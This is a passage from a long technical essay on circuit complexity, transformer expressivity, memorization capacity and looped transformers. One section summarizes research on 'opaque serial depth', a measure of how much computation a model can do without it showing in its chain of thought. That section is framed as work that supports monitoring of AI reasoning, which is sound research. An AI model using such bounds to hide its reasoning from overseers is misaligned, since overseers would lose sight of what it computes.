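Each extra level only reduces the exponent in parity's gate count to a smaller root of n. Håstad also studied functions for which a single level makes a far larger difference, which Michael Sipser had defined by trees of alternating AND and OR gates. A circuit of depth k for such a function needs a number of gates proportional to the number of inputs, while a circuit of depth k − 1 needs exponentially many.

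A shallow circuit can still be smaller than a complete table. Leslie Valiant proved that any circuit of two-input gates with size proportional to n and depth proportional to log n can be converted to an equivalent circuit of depth three with 2 to the power of O(n/log log n) gates. This is still impractically many for large n, but the exponent is smaller than the table's by a factor that grows very slowly with n.

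Most functions gain much less from extra depth than parity does. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) gives the smallest depth-three circuit for a random function as about 2^(n/2) gates. For 100 bits, that is 2⁵⁰ gates, whereas the block construction computes parity with about 10,000. Even the figure of 2^(n/2) overstates the benefit of the third level, because a gate with unlimited inputs can hold a lot of information in its wiring, so 2^(n/2) gates have room for all 2ⁿ entries of the table. *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two* (2017) instead counts every appearance of an input bit, in circuits that use each intermediate result only once. A typical function still needs about 2ⁿ/log n such appearances at depth three.

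For decades, nobody could name an explicit function that needed substantially more than 2^√n gates at depth three. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (2026) reports that OpenAI has constructed one, and that other researchers soon extended the result to every fixed depth. It also cites a proof by Lecomte and Ramakrishnan that parity is essentially the worst case among functions that depend only on the number of 1s in the input. Every such function has a depth-d circuit of size at most 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))), where c is a constant.

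### Threshold gates

Håstad's bound applies to circuits built from NOT gates and from AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. Using different gates can remove the difficulty altogether. A *threshold gate* multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set value.

A depth-two circuit of 21 threshold gates can compute the parity of 20 bits. Twenty of the gates each read all the bits. The first outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on up to the twentieth. If seven bits are 1, the first seven gates output 1 and the rest output 0. The final gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If eight bits were 1, the result would be 0. The same construction computes the parity of n bits with n + 1 gates.

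Håstad's proof fails for these circuits because no single input determines the output of a majority gate. If about half of the fixed bits are 0 and half are 1, the gate still computes something close to the majority of the remaining bits, so its level does not collapse. Håstad also proved that majority needs exponentially many AND and OR gates at any fixed depth, with the same exponent as parity, so one threshold gate can replace an exponentially large shallow circuit of AND and OR gates.

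Razborov and Smolensky proved that parity still needs exponential size at fixed depth if the circuit also has gates that test whether the number of 1s is divisible by three. Threshold gates, however, remove this bound, and theorists model transformers with threshold circuits, so the bound doesn't carry over to language models.

### A different circuit for each length

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so handling every length requires a *family* of circuits, one for each input length n. An algorithm uses the same instructions at every length, but the circuits in a family can be completely unrelated. Circuits are therefore called a *non-uniform* model of computation.

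This freedom lets a small circuit contain an arbitrary table. For 1,000 input bits, a circuit can ignore all but the first ten and look those up in a table of 1,024 random entries, which takes about 4,000 two-input gates. For 2,000 input bits, a circuit can use 11 of them and a new table whose entries are unrelated to those in the first. The size stays roughly proportional to the number of input bits, so these count as small circuits, but no short set of instructions describes the whole family.

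Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give a more extreme example. Number all possible programs, and define a set that contains the string of n 1s exactly when program n outputs 1 on that string. This set is undecidable, meaning no program can determine for every string whether it belongs. But only one string of each length can belong, the string of all 1s. If it does, a circuit that takes the AND of all its inputs is correct, and if it doesn't, a circuit that always outputs 0 is correct. So a tiny correct circuit exists for every n, although no general method can determine which of the two it is.

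Polynomial-size circuits decide exactly the problems in P/poly, the class of problems that programs can solve in polynomial time with polynomial-length advice. Arora and Barak prove this in both directions. A program can take a circuit's description as its advice and simulate the circuit gate by gate. Conversely, we can turn a program into a circuit by laying out its steps as successive layers of gates and building the advice string into the wiring. For this second direction, Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, cite a theorem by Pippenger and Fischer that T steps require only about T log T gates.

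Theorists exclude arbitrary tables by requiring a single program, using very little memory, to generate the circuit for every input length. A family of circuits that meets this condition is called *uniform*. Arora and Barak show that uniform families of polynomial size decide exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time. To count as an algorithm, a family of circuits therefore needs a short description of the whole family as well as a small circuit for each length.

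Advice probably doesn't make every hard problem easy. Karp and Lipton proved that if polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes that extends NP, would collapse to its second level. Most theorists think such a collapse is unlikely.

A trained network resembles a circuit with its parameters built in as advice. Arora and Barak imagine a government spending as much as it did on the Manhattan Project to find one small circuit that solves logic problems with up to 100,000 variables, and then manufacturing it as a chip. Training a large model is similar in that a large initial effort produces something reusable. But training is itself a program, so it can't produce an uncomputable advice bit unless the data already contain it.

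Non-uniformity also limits what we can conclude from a network's size. A network that computes the parity of 20 bits with the equivalent of nineteen small tables is far smaller than a full lookup table. But to handle a twenty-first bit, it needs a twentieth table, which the existing nineteen don't provide.

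## What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer processes all n tokens of its input at once and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer updates these lists in two stages. The first, called *attention*, scores how relevant the other tokens are to each token, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the other tokens' lists. The second passes each token's list separately through a small network. A longer input adds more tokens to process in parallel, but no more layers. A forward pass therefore resembles a circuit whose size grows with the input while its depth stays fixed.

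### From attention to threshold gates

The class TC⁰ contains the functions that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers if its numbers have only about log n bits each, where n is the input length.

Most of the arithmetic is easy to simulate because the numbers are short. For an input of n = 1,024 tokens, log n is 10. Multiplying two ten-bit numbers is a function of 20 bits, so its lookup table has 1,048,576 rows, which is n². The circuit can therefore use a small lookup table for every multiplication, division and exponential and still have a size polynomial in n.

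The averages are harder to compute, because each one combines numbers from all n positions. Threshold gates can add these numbers in two levels, much as they compute parity. Suppose a circuit has to add 1,000 ten-bit numbers, whose total is at most 1,023,000. One gate tests whether the total is at least 1, another whether it is at least 2, and so on, which takes about a million gates. Each binary digit of the total is an alternating sum of the gates' outputs. The last digit uses every gate, the second-to-last uses every second gate, and the third-to-last uses every fourth.

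Each layer therefore needs a fixed number of levels and a polynomial number of gates, and a hundred layers need a hundred times as many of each.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that with about log n bits of precision, a transformer can represent an average over n positions accurately enough to count, but with a constant number of bits it can't. At constant precision, transformers fall into the smaller class AC⁰, whose circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates, so Håstad's bound rules out parity on long inputs. Real models are hard to place between these two idealizations. Many use 16-bit numbers, which is a constant precision but also equals log₂ n for an input of 65,536 tokens.

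*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that transformers stay within these classes even if their width grows polynomially with the input length. Transformers with a fixed number of layers reach these limits if they have enough blank tokens to use as working space. They can then compute everything in AC⁰ at constant precision and everything in TC⁰ at growing precision, as long as a program with very little memory can generate the circuits.

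### Five cups and a ball

The next class up is NC¹, which allows polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates with depth proportional to log n. NC¹ contains TC⁰ and, according to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), the standard belief is that it is strictly larger, though this is unproven.

In a shell game with five cups, a ball starts under one cup and the cups are rearranged n times. The task is to find where the ball ends up, given its starting position and the list of rearrangements. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and log n bits of precision can solve it for every n. Constant-depth threshold circuits can solve the four-cup version.

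A proof of this limit still seems far away. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) reports that nobody has a strong lower bound even for threshold circuits of depth three. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in the field but said it gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

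Some problems probably need far more depth than the cup problem does. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. If widely believed conjectures hold, even circuits of depth log n can't solve this problem.

Chain of thought removes the limit by adding serial steps. In the shell game, the model can write down the ball's position after every shuffle, so each forward pass only has to look up the previous position and apply one shuffle. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarizes results showing that a chain of about log n tokens helps only modestly, but one proportional to n is enough for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do. A chain of T tokens can simulate any Boolean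 circuit with T gates, since the model can write the value of one gate per token.

### What missing layers cost

Knowing that a task is outside TC⁰ isn't enough to work out how much larger a network must be if it has too few layers. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues calculated this in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) for a task that includes the shell game. The network receives k moves from a *group* and has to output their combined effect. A group is a set of reversible moves in which any two moves in succession amount to another move in the set. For example, the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle form a group of six moves. For 20 of these moves, a table would need 6²⁰ entries, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, one for each possible sequence.

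A recurrent network, which processes the sequence one element at a time, composes k moves in k steps. A network with more layers can compose neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on, because how the moves are grouped doesn't affect the result. This takes about log k layers, or five for 20 moves. The two-layer networks that Marchetti and colleagues studied have to combine all the moves at once and need a width of order 2ᵏ, or about a million for 20 moves.

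The exponential width comes from having to multiply many numbers together in one go. We can represent each move as a grid of numbers, so that composing moves means multiplying grids. But each hidden unit in these networks can only add up its inputs and apply a polynomial of degree k, such as the k-th power, to the sum. For two factors, the quarter-squares identity needs only two squares. Three factors need four cubes:

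abc = (1/24)((a + b + c)³ − (a + b − c)³ − (a − b + c)³ − (−a + b + c)³).

Every further factor doubles the number of terms.

The table for the triangle has over three billion times as many entries as this network has units, so even with a million units the network isn't a table. The exponential width depends on what each unit can do as well as on the number of layers. Parity is the same task for a group of two moves, "flip" and "don't flip", and 21 threshold gates in two layers are enough to compute it for 20 bits.

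Many other step-by-step tasks allow regrouping. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time, and the current state and the symbol determine the next state. Running one may require much less serial depth than the length of the input. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent* (Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) takes the depth to be the length of the input because each state depends on the one before, but that is the depth of computing the states one at a time.

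Liu and colleagues proved this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). Each symbol corresponds to a small table that gives the next state for every current state. Combining the tables for two neighbouring symbols gives one table for the pair, so a transformer can combine all n tables in about log n layers. For the five cups, combining 1,024 shuffles takes ten rounds.

Some automata need even fewer layers. One example is a lamp with an "on" button, an "off" button and a third button that does nothing. Its state depends only on the last press of "on" or "off", which a single attention step can find. A counter that returns to zero after every seventh symbol is also easy, because threshold gates can count the symbols and work out the remainder. Liu and colleagues proved that for automata built entirely from such memories and counters, the number of layers needed depends on the number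 of states but not on the length of the input. This result covers the game with four cups but not the game with five. When Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on automata, the models often reached nearly perfect accuracy, but were less accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with a different mix of symbols.

These shortcuts require a lot of computation and memory when there are many states. A step-by-step run follows only one state, but a shortcut has to compute where every possible state would lead, because the actual state isn't known yet. With a million states, each intermediate result is a table of a million entries.

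Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, studied a task where this matters. The input gives a starting number between 1 and N, followed by several functions, each written out as a table of N entries. The model has to apply the first function to the starting number, the second function to the result, and so on. A person with a notepad could do this in one reading by writing down the starting number, waiting for that entry in the first table, replacing the number with the entry, and doing the same with each later table. The notepad never holds more than about log N bits.

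State-space models (SSMs) also read the input in order. Each layer keeps a memory of d numbers with p bits each, and updates it at every token by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a vector. The matrix depends on the current token and the output of the layer below, but not on the layer's own memory. A layer therefore can't check whether the current entry is the one its memory refers to. The layer above can, because it receives that memory as input. Each extra layer can apply one more function, so K + 1 layers are enough for K functions, with a single number of about log N bits in each layer's memory.

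A model with slightly fewer layers can need much more memory. Zubić and colleagues proved that if an SSM with L layers can compose L + 3 functions, then d²p is at least proportional to N/L³. If N goes from a million to a trillion, the resulting lower bound on dp, the memory per layer, rises by a factor of 1,000. With four more layers, the memory needed grows with log N, which only doubles.

The proof treats the model as a group of people who each hold one table and exchange messages in L rounds, one for each layer. To describe a table's whole effect on a layer's memory, its holder needs to send only d² + d numbers. Earlier results on communication games of this kind show that the messages have to be long if there are too few rounds.

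The lower bound still holds for an SSM with chain of thought if the model starts writing only after it has read all the tables. But if it can write one token after each token it reads, a single layer with about log N bits of memory can compose any number of functions. The timing matters less for a transformer because it can attend to the tables again.

These are worst-case results for one task, and Zubić and colleagues don't claim that every task with many steps behaves this way. Their constructions are also less constrained than real SSMs such as Mamba, and training might not find them.

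### Adding without waiting for the carry

Zhang and colleagues give a fair description of a lookup table, but their argument doesn't show that a shallow, wide network must store its answers. They argue that a network can memorize the products of large numbers during training and retrieve them with one matrix multiplication, which avoids the steps needed to compute them. They add that this requires exponentially more space and fails on numbers too large for the table.

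They rule out the alternative by arguing that a fixed number of layers can't multiply large numbers, because adding the digit products in pairs takes about log n steps. But they also count a matrix multiplication, which adds n terms, as one step. A network that can add n terms in one step doesn't have to add the products in pairs. Yuan and colleagues go further and claim that a fixed number of layers can't even add multi-digit numbers.

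Addition looks sequential because, in the schoolbook method, each digit of the answer depends on the carry from the place to its right. In 4,738 + 5,264, the units add to 12, so we carry 1 to the tens. That makes the tens add to 10 instead of 9, so we carry 1 to the hundreds, and so on until we reach 10,002.

*Carry-lookahead* addition, which computer hardware uses, avoids the wait. It first adds the digits in every place at the same time, which gives 9, 9, 9 and 12. A place with 10 or more produces a carry, and a place with 9 passes on any carry it receives. So a place receives a carry exactly when some place to its right has 10 or more and every place in between has 9. The circuit can check this for all places at once. Here the tens, hundreds and thousands all receive a carry from the units, so all three 9s become 0s at the same time.

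A circuit can add two 20-bit numbers with five levels of gates. The first level finds the places that produce or pass on carries. The next two levels compute all the carries, with one AND gate for each pair of a place where a carry could start and a place it could reach. The last two levels add the carries in.

| Way of adding two 20-bit numbers | Size | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook, with two-input gates | about 180 gates | about 40 |
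| Carry-lookahead, with AND and OR gates of any number of inputs | at most 370 gates | 5 |
| Complete table | about 1.1 trillion rows | 2 |

The carry-lookahead circuit has five levels for numbers of any length, and its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. It is a parallel algorithm rather than a lookup table. It also uses no threshold gates, so addition is in AC⁰.

Multiplication does need threshold gates. For two 1,000-bit numbers, AND gates first compute the million products of single bits, which form 1,000 shifted rows to add. The rows are cut into blocks of ten columns. In each block, threshold gates add 1,000 ten-bit numbers in two levels, as they do for attention. Each total fits into 20 bits, so it overlaps with the next block but no further. The totals of the odd-numbered blocks therefore fit side by side as one long number, and those of the even-numbered blocks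 as another. A carry-lookahead adder then adds these two numbers. The whole circuit has eight levels for numbers of any length, and its size grows slightly more slowly than n³ for n-bit numbers. For 1,000-bit numbers, it has about 200 million gates, while a complete multiplication table would have 2²⁰⁰⁰ entries.

A circuit can sort n numbers by comparing all pairs simultaneously. Counting how many numbers are smaller than a given one determines its position in the sorted list, and a few more levels put it there. For 1,000 numbers, this takes 499,500 comparisons. A good sequential method needs only about 10,000, but many of them depend on the results of earlier ones.

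Networks can carry out all of these circuits directly. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For whole numbers s and t, the expression

ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t)

equals 1 if s is at least t and 0 if it isn't, so two ReLUs can do the work of a threshold gate.

Yuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which transformers make mistakes with carries and do worse on longer numbers. Since shallow circuits for addition exist, these failures are evidence about what transformers learn in training rather than what a fixed number of layers can compute. To infer from a network's shape that it stores a table, we would have to know that the task has no small shallow circuit. We know this for a random function, but a random function has no small deep circuit either.

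A deep network can also act as a lookup table. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (He, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers can approximate any function that satisfies a certain smoothness condition. In the paper's construction, the first layers round the input to a point on a grid, one attention layer gives each grid point its own identifier, and many more layers convert the identifiers into stored outputs. Suppose the function has eight inputs, and its output changes at most in proportion to changes in them. Ignoring constants, approximating it to within 0.1 then takes 10⁸ layers, because the grid has ten divisions in each of eight directions. The construction has to work for every such function, including those with no structure beyond smoothness, so it can't rely on extra structure to shorten the computation. The paper's lower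 bound is only about 100 layers, so much shallower constructions may exist.

### A hundred layers and a million tokens

The TC⁰ limit applies to inputs that grow without bound while the number of layers stays fixed. It doesn't rule out any function for a single model with a maximum input length, because every function on bounded inputs has a constant-depth circuit, even if that circuit is only a lookup table. The limit also gives little indication of how long an input must be before the difficulty starts. A million shuffles of five cups can be combined in pairs in about 20 rounds, since log₂ of a million is about 20, so a model with a hundred layers could follow them all in one forward pass if each round needed no more than five layers.

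Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to know how much reasoning a model can do without showing it in its chain of thought. They replace the asymptotic classes with a number for each model, its *opaque serial depth*. This is the length of the longest computation the model can do without passing through something readable, such as a written token. They measure this depth in circuits whose gates each combine two numbers or apply a function to one, so adding n numbers takes about log n levels.

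The calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 levels, for the model with 1 billion parameters, to 11,662, for the one with 27 billion. Input length has little effect, accounting for only 340 of the 11,662 levels at its maximum.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure in which a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so their figures aren't directly comparable. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and an input of S tokens, they estimate the depth as

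L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and an input of about a million tokens would have a depth of 8,900. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with chain of thought above 17,000, and they report that depth has grown slowly over the years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has stated that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

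By comparison, a schoolbook adder for 1,000-bit numbers is about 2,000 levels deep. But a network can't use its levels freely. In the example with 100 layers, 72 of the 89 levels in each layer add up the terms of matrix products and averages. If we count only steps in which the network can do something new with an earlier result, the depth is closer to the number of layers. All these figures are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function.

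Both definitions also limit the size of the circuit. Without a limit, a giant lookup table could replace any network, and we would learn nothing from the measure about how the network computes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the size to be polynomial in the number of parameters. Sheffield and colleagues allow up to 10²⁶ gates, and they think such a loose limit is safe because complexity theorists doubt that a modest increase in width can generally make up for missing depth. If the theorists are right, a network with too few layers for a task that has no parallel algorithm can't compensate by being somewhat wider. In a single forward pass, it could at best look up stored answers for some of the inputs.

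## Parameters as storage and repeated layers as time

A network with too few layers to compute an answer may still have room to store it. The number of answers it can store depends on how much information its parameters can hold, and theoretical and experimental estimates of that capacity differ widely.

### Memorizing arbitrary labels

Suppose someone picks N points and labels each one at random, so that a network can only memorize the labels. How large must the network be so that, for any choice of points and labels, some setting of its parameters reproduces all the labels?

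One hidden layer of ReLUs can do this with 2N + d parameters, where d is the number of coordinates of each point. The first d parameters project the points onto a line, which puts them in order. Each of N ReLUs then adds a bend to the output, with one parameter for the bend's position and one for its sharpness. A bend between every two neighbouring points lets the output match every label. For a million points in the plane, this takes 2,000,002 parameters, so the solution is like a table with two parameters per entry.

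Deeper networks can manage with far fewer. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, proved that a network of width W and depth L can memorize any N labels if W²L² is proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors and provided that the points are not extremely close together. A network of this shape has about W²L parameters, so the condition is roughly

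parameters × layers = N.

This tradeoff has the same form as ST = N, the curve for inverting permutations, with parameters as the storage and layers as the time. To memorize a million labels, a network with 100 layers would need on the order of 10,000 parameters, and one with 1,000 layers would need only about 1,000. Yang and Yang also proved a nearly matching lower bound.

The network projects the points onto a line and divides them into blocks. It stores the positions of all the points in a block as one long binary number, and their labels as another. The early layers find the block that an input belongs to and fetch its two numbers. Later layers unpack both numbers a little at a time, compare each stored position with the input, and output the matching point's label. These extra layers search through a block, much as a program with checkpoints steps through part of a cycle.

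The saving disappears when we count bits instead of parameters. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so a network with 1,000 parameters has to store an average of 1,000 bits in each. Yang and Yang's parameters are longer still, because they also store the points' positions. For a million points on a line, at least a millionth of a unit apart, their narrowest networks group the points into blocks of 125 and use 64 bits per position, so the positions in one block take 8,000 bits. Real networks usually store each parameter in about 16 bits. Lupanov's circuits make the same kind of saving, since they have fewer gates than the table has rows, but describing them takes about as many bits as there are rows.

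### Bits per parameter

The theorems describe what a network could store with the best possible parameters, which training may not find. Experimenters therefore measure *knowledge capacity*, the number of bits of arbitrary factual information that a trained network holds, often reported per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much language models store by training them on biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, then wrote biographies in varied wording. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, one person's attributes contain about 48 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li used how well each model predicted the attributes to calculate a lower bound on the number of bits it stored.

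Models of many widths and depths levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, so one person's attributes take up about 24 parameters. Reaching this capacity required about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and with 100 exposures the capacity was about 1 bit per parameter. When training also included seven tokens of unrelated text for each useful one, models given 100 exposures stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it. Putting a special token in front of the useful text raised this to half.

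Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704. A model that has memorized a sequence predicts it well, so a compression program using the model's predictions could write the sequence in fewer bits. The amount memorized is the total number of bits saved across all the sequences. As the training set grew, this total rose and then stopped at a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

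Morris and colleagues comment on the difference only by describing the figure of 2 bits as an estimate made "via quantization", or rounding the parameters to fewer bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li found 2 bits per parameter before any rounding, and rounding to 8 bits left the figure unchanged. (Rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7.)

The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. A model that memorizes random strings only has to continue each one exactly as it appeared, while a model that learns biographies has to connect a person to the same facts across many wordings. The amount of training also differs greatly. About 36,000 random sequences fill the 6.9-million-parameter model of Morris and colleagues, and their training runs were long enough to show each one more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that more than 1,000 exposures would add little, but the two experiments differ in too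 many ways to settle this.

The number of bits stored per parameter varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data experiment with another family of transformers and found 0.78 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured about 2 bits in adapters, small sets of parameters that developers add to a finished model, and describes its estimates as lower bounds because training was short. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 2 to 4 bits as the working range for whole models. Capacity rises in proportion to the number of parameters in all these experiments, so we can use 2 bits per parameter for rough calculations where a factor of two either way doesn't matter.

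Trained networks do not appear to exchange parameters for layers in the way Yang and Yang proved possible. If they did, deeper models would store more per parameter, and higher precision would increase capacity substantially. But at a width of 256, Morris and colleagues measured 3.66 bits per parameter with two layers and 3.65 with eight. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

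### How large a multiplication table fits

The product of two three-digit numbers is below a million, so it fits in 20 bits, and a million of these products take 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a network would need 10 million parameters to store every product separately.

| Digits in each number | Products | Bits per product | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 20 | 10 million |
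| 4 | 10⁸ | 27 | 1.35 billion |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 34 | 170 billion |
| 6 | 10¹² | 40 | 20 trillion |

Herwart's whole book would take up only 2 percent of the small model Qwen2-0.5B. So if a language model multiplies three-digit numbers correctly, we can't tell from its size whether it stored the products or computed them.

For six-digit numbers, the table would take 20 trillion bits, even if it stored each product only once for both orders, since a × b = b × a. A trillion 16-bit parameters contain only 16 trillion bits, so a model of that size that could give any six-digit product in one forward pass would have to compute at least part of the answer. Training would also be an obstacle, because showing every product 1,000 times takes 10¹⁵ examples, over 80 times the number of tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen2-0.5B.

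### Running the same layers again

Each layer added to an ordinary transformer has its own parameters and runs as another serial step, so it adds both storage and time. A *looped transformer* applies the same layers several times, which adds serial steps without adding parameters. Comparing it with an unlooped model that has the same number of parameters shows the effect of extra time, while comparing it with an unlooped model that runs the same number of steps, each with its own layer, shows the effect of extra storage.

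Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, made the first comparison using data about Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. They trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters, running the layers once in some models and four times in others. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the extra passes added no measurable storage.

The results were very different for a task with little to remember. The models had to evaluate expressions such as (a × b) + c modulo 23, meaning the remainder after division by 23, and give the answer without writing anything in between. A complete table for one operation has only 529 entries. But an expression with ten operations contains eleven numbers, which allows about 10¹⁵ combinations, so no model of this size could store the answers. The accuracies, in percent, were:

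| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, run 6 times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 12 separate layers | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The 12-layer network had six times the storage of the two-layer loop but did no better. It could have represented anything the loops did by using the same parameters in multiple layers, so its poor result at 24 operations must be due to training.

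Zhu and colleagues also proved that loops can combine stored facts in parallel. Suppose the parameters contain a network of links between n items, the prompt adds more links, and the task is to determine whether one item leads to another. A single layer can join every pair of adjacent paths in one pass, so the paths found so far double in length with each loop. A route of 1,000 links then takes about ten loops instead of 1,000 steps. The layer has to be wide, with two numbers per item at every position, and the proof uses a simplified transformer.

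Zhu and colleagues trained two looped models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. With four loops, these match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. They save memory rather than computation, since four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 5.6 billion. Extra loops help only up to the four used in training. The smaller model scored 41.2 on MMLU with one loop, 67.5 with four and 64.5 with eight.

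### What fewer parameters cost

Saunshi and colleagues (2025) compared looped and ordinary models of equal depth. The looped models did about as well on reasoning and much worse on memorization, according to the summary in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026).

*LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) made a similar comparison between a 24-layer model of about a billion parameters and a model with three layers run eight times, which had an eighth as many layer parameters. The looped model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, was 10.91, compared with 9.49 for the 24-layer model. Its average accuracy on ten language tasks was 42.9 percent, compared with 45.3 percent. Perplexity improved to 10.28 and accuracy to 44.8 percent when the looped model received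 its progress through the loop as an input at each pass and was also trained to work with fewer passes. Much of the gap was therefore due to how the loop worked rather than to missing storage.

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured how well repeating layers substitutes for adding parameters. They trained 116 models with 20 layers' worth of steps each, in which a middle block ran one, two, four or eight times. Running a block r times reduced prediction error about as much as multiplying its parameters by r^0.46. An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a layer helps as much as adding a new one, and an exponent of 0 would mean that repeating it doesn't help at all. By this formula, running a block four times is equivalent to having 1.9 times as many parameters in it. A looped model with 410 million parameters did as well as an unlooped one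 with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

The exponent depends on the model's design and training. Widening the channel that carries information between passes raised it to 0.65, and a common training shortcut lowered it to 0.38. It also describes prediction error on ordinary web text, where some tokens depend on stored facts and others on computed steps. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it would be close to 0 for pure fact recall and much higher for modular arithmetic.

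### Adding loops and memory separately

In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) added time and storage to the same model. They started with a 12-layer transformer of about 200 million parameters and let each layer set its own number of repeats, up to three. Then they added memory banks with about 10 million more parameters, which every layer could access. They measured performance on mathematics by the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, where lower is better.

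| Model | Commonsense accuracy | Mathematics, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 0.477 | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 loops | 0.501 | 1.687 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 loops, memory | 0.472 to 0.511 | 1.616 to 1.662 |
| 36 separate layers | 0.523 | 1.801 |

Looping helped most with mathematics, where the looped model beat a model with three times as many separate layers. The model with more layers did better on commonsense questions, which depend more on stored knowledge, even when the looped model was allowed up to seven loops.

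The evidence for the memory banks is weaker. The range in the table comes from three versions that differ only in how open the connection to the memory was at the start of training. The most open version improved commonsense accuracy by a point, but the other two did worse than loops alone. Frey and colleagues call their results preliminary, and such small differences at this scale could easily be noise.

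### How long a lookup takes

Storing more facts might also make each one slower to find. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues tested this in November 2026 in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* They trained looped models on facts about 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 invented people and fitted a small decoder after each loop to measure how much of the answer it could read. A birth city, for example, is one of 200 possibilities, so it contains 7.64 bits.

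Answers took longer to appear when models had to memorize more people. In models with four loops, decoders could read 95 percent of the final information after about 2.0, 3.0 and 3.8 loops as the number of people increased. By the end, decoders could read nearly the same amount from all the models. This looks like a law relating storage to search time, as in Hellman's tables.

But models with eight loops took nearly twice as many loops to reach the same point with the same facts, so the computation was spread over the loops available. Massoli and colleagues then trained models to give the right answer after every loop instead of only after the last, with a separate output stage for each loop. In all eight configurations, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop. One pass through an 11-layer block is therefore enough to find the stored facts, and the delay in the earlier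 models came from how they were trained.

Loops are more useful when one lookup depends on another. Massoli and colleagues also studied a model that had memorized relations between entities. Given only a starting entity and a list of relations, it had to follow the chain to the final entity. After running its four layers six times, it could answer most questions with 12 relations. The intermediate entities became readable in the order of the chain. When the researchers replaced the part of the model's internal state that represented one of these entities, the later entities and the final answer changed to match. If the replacement came from a different chain that had reached the same entity, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5 percent of cases. The model was repeatedly reading the same stored relations, using each result for the next lookup.

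### A table inside the transformer

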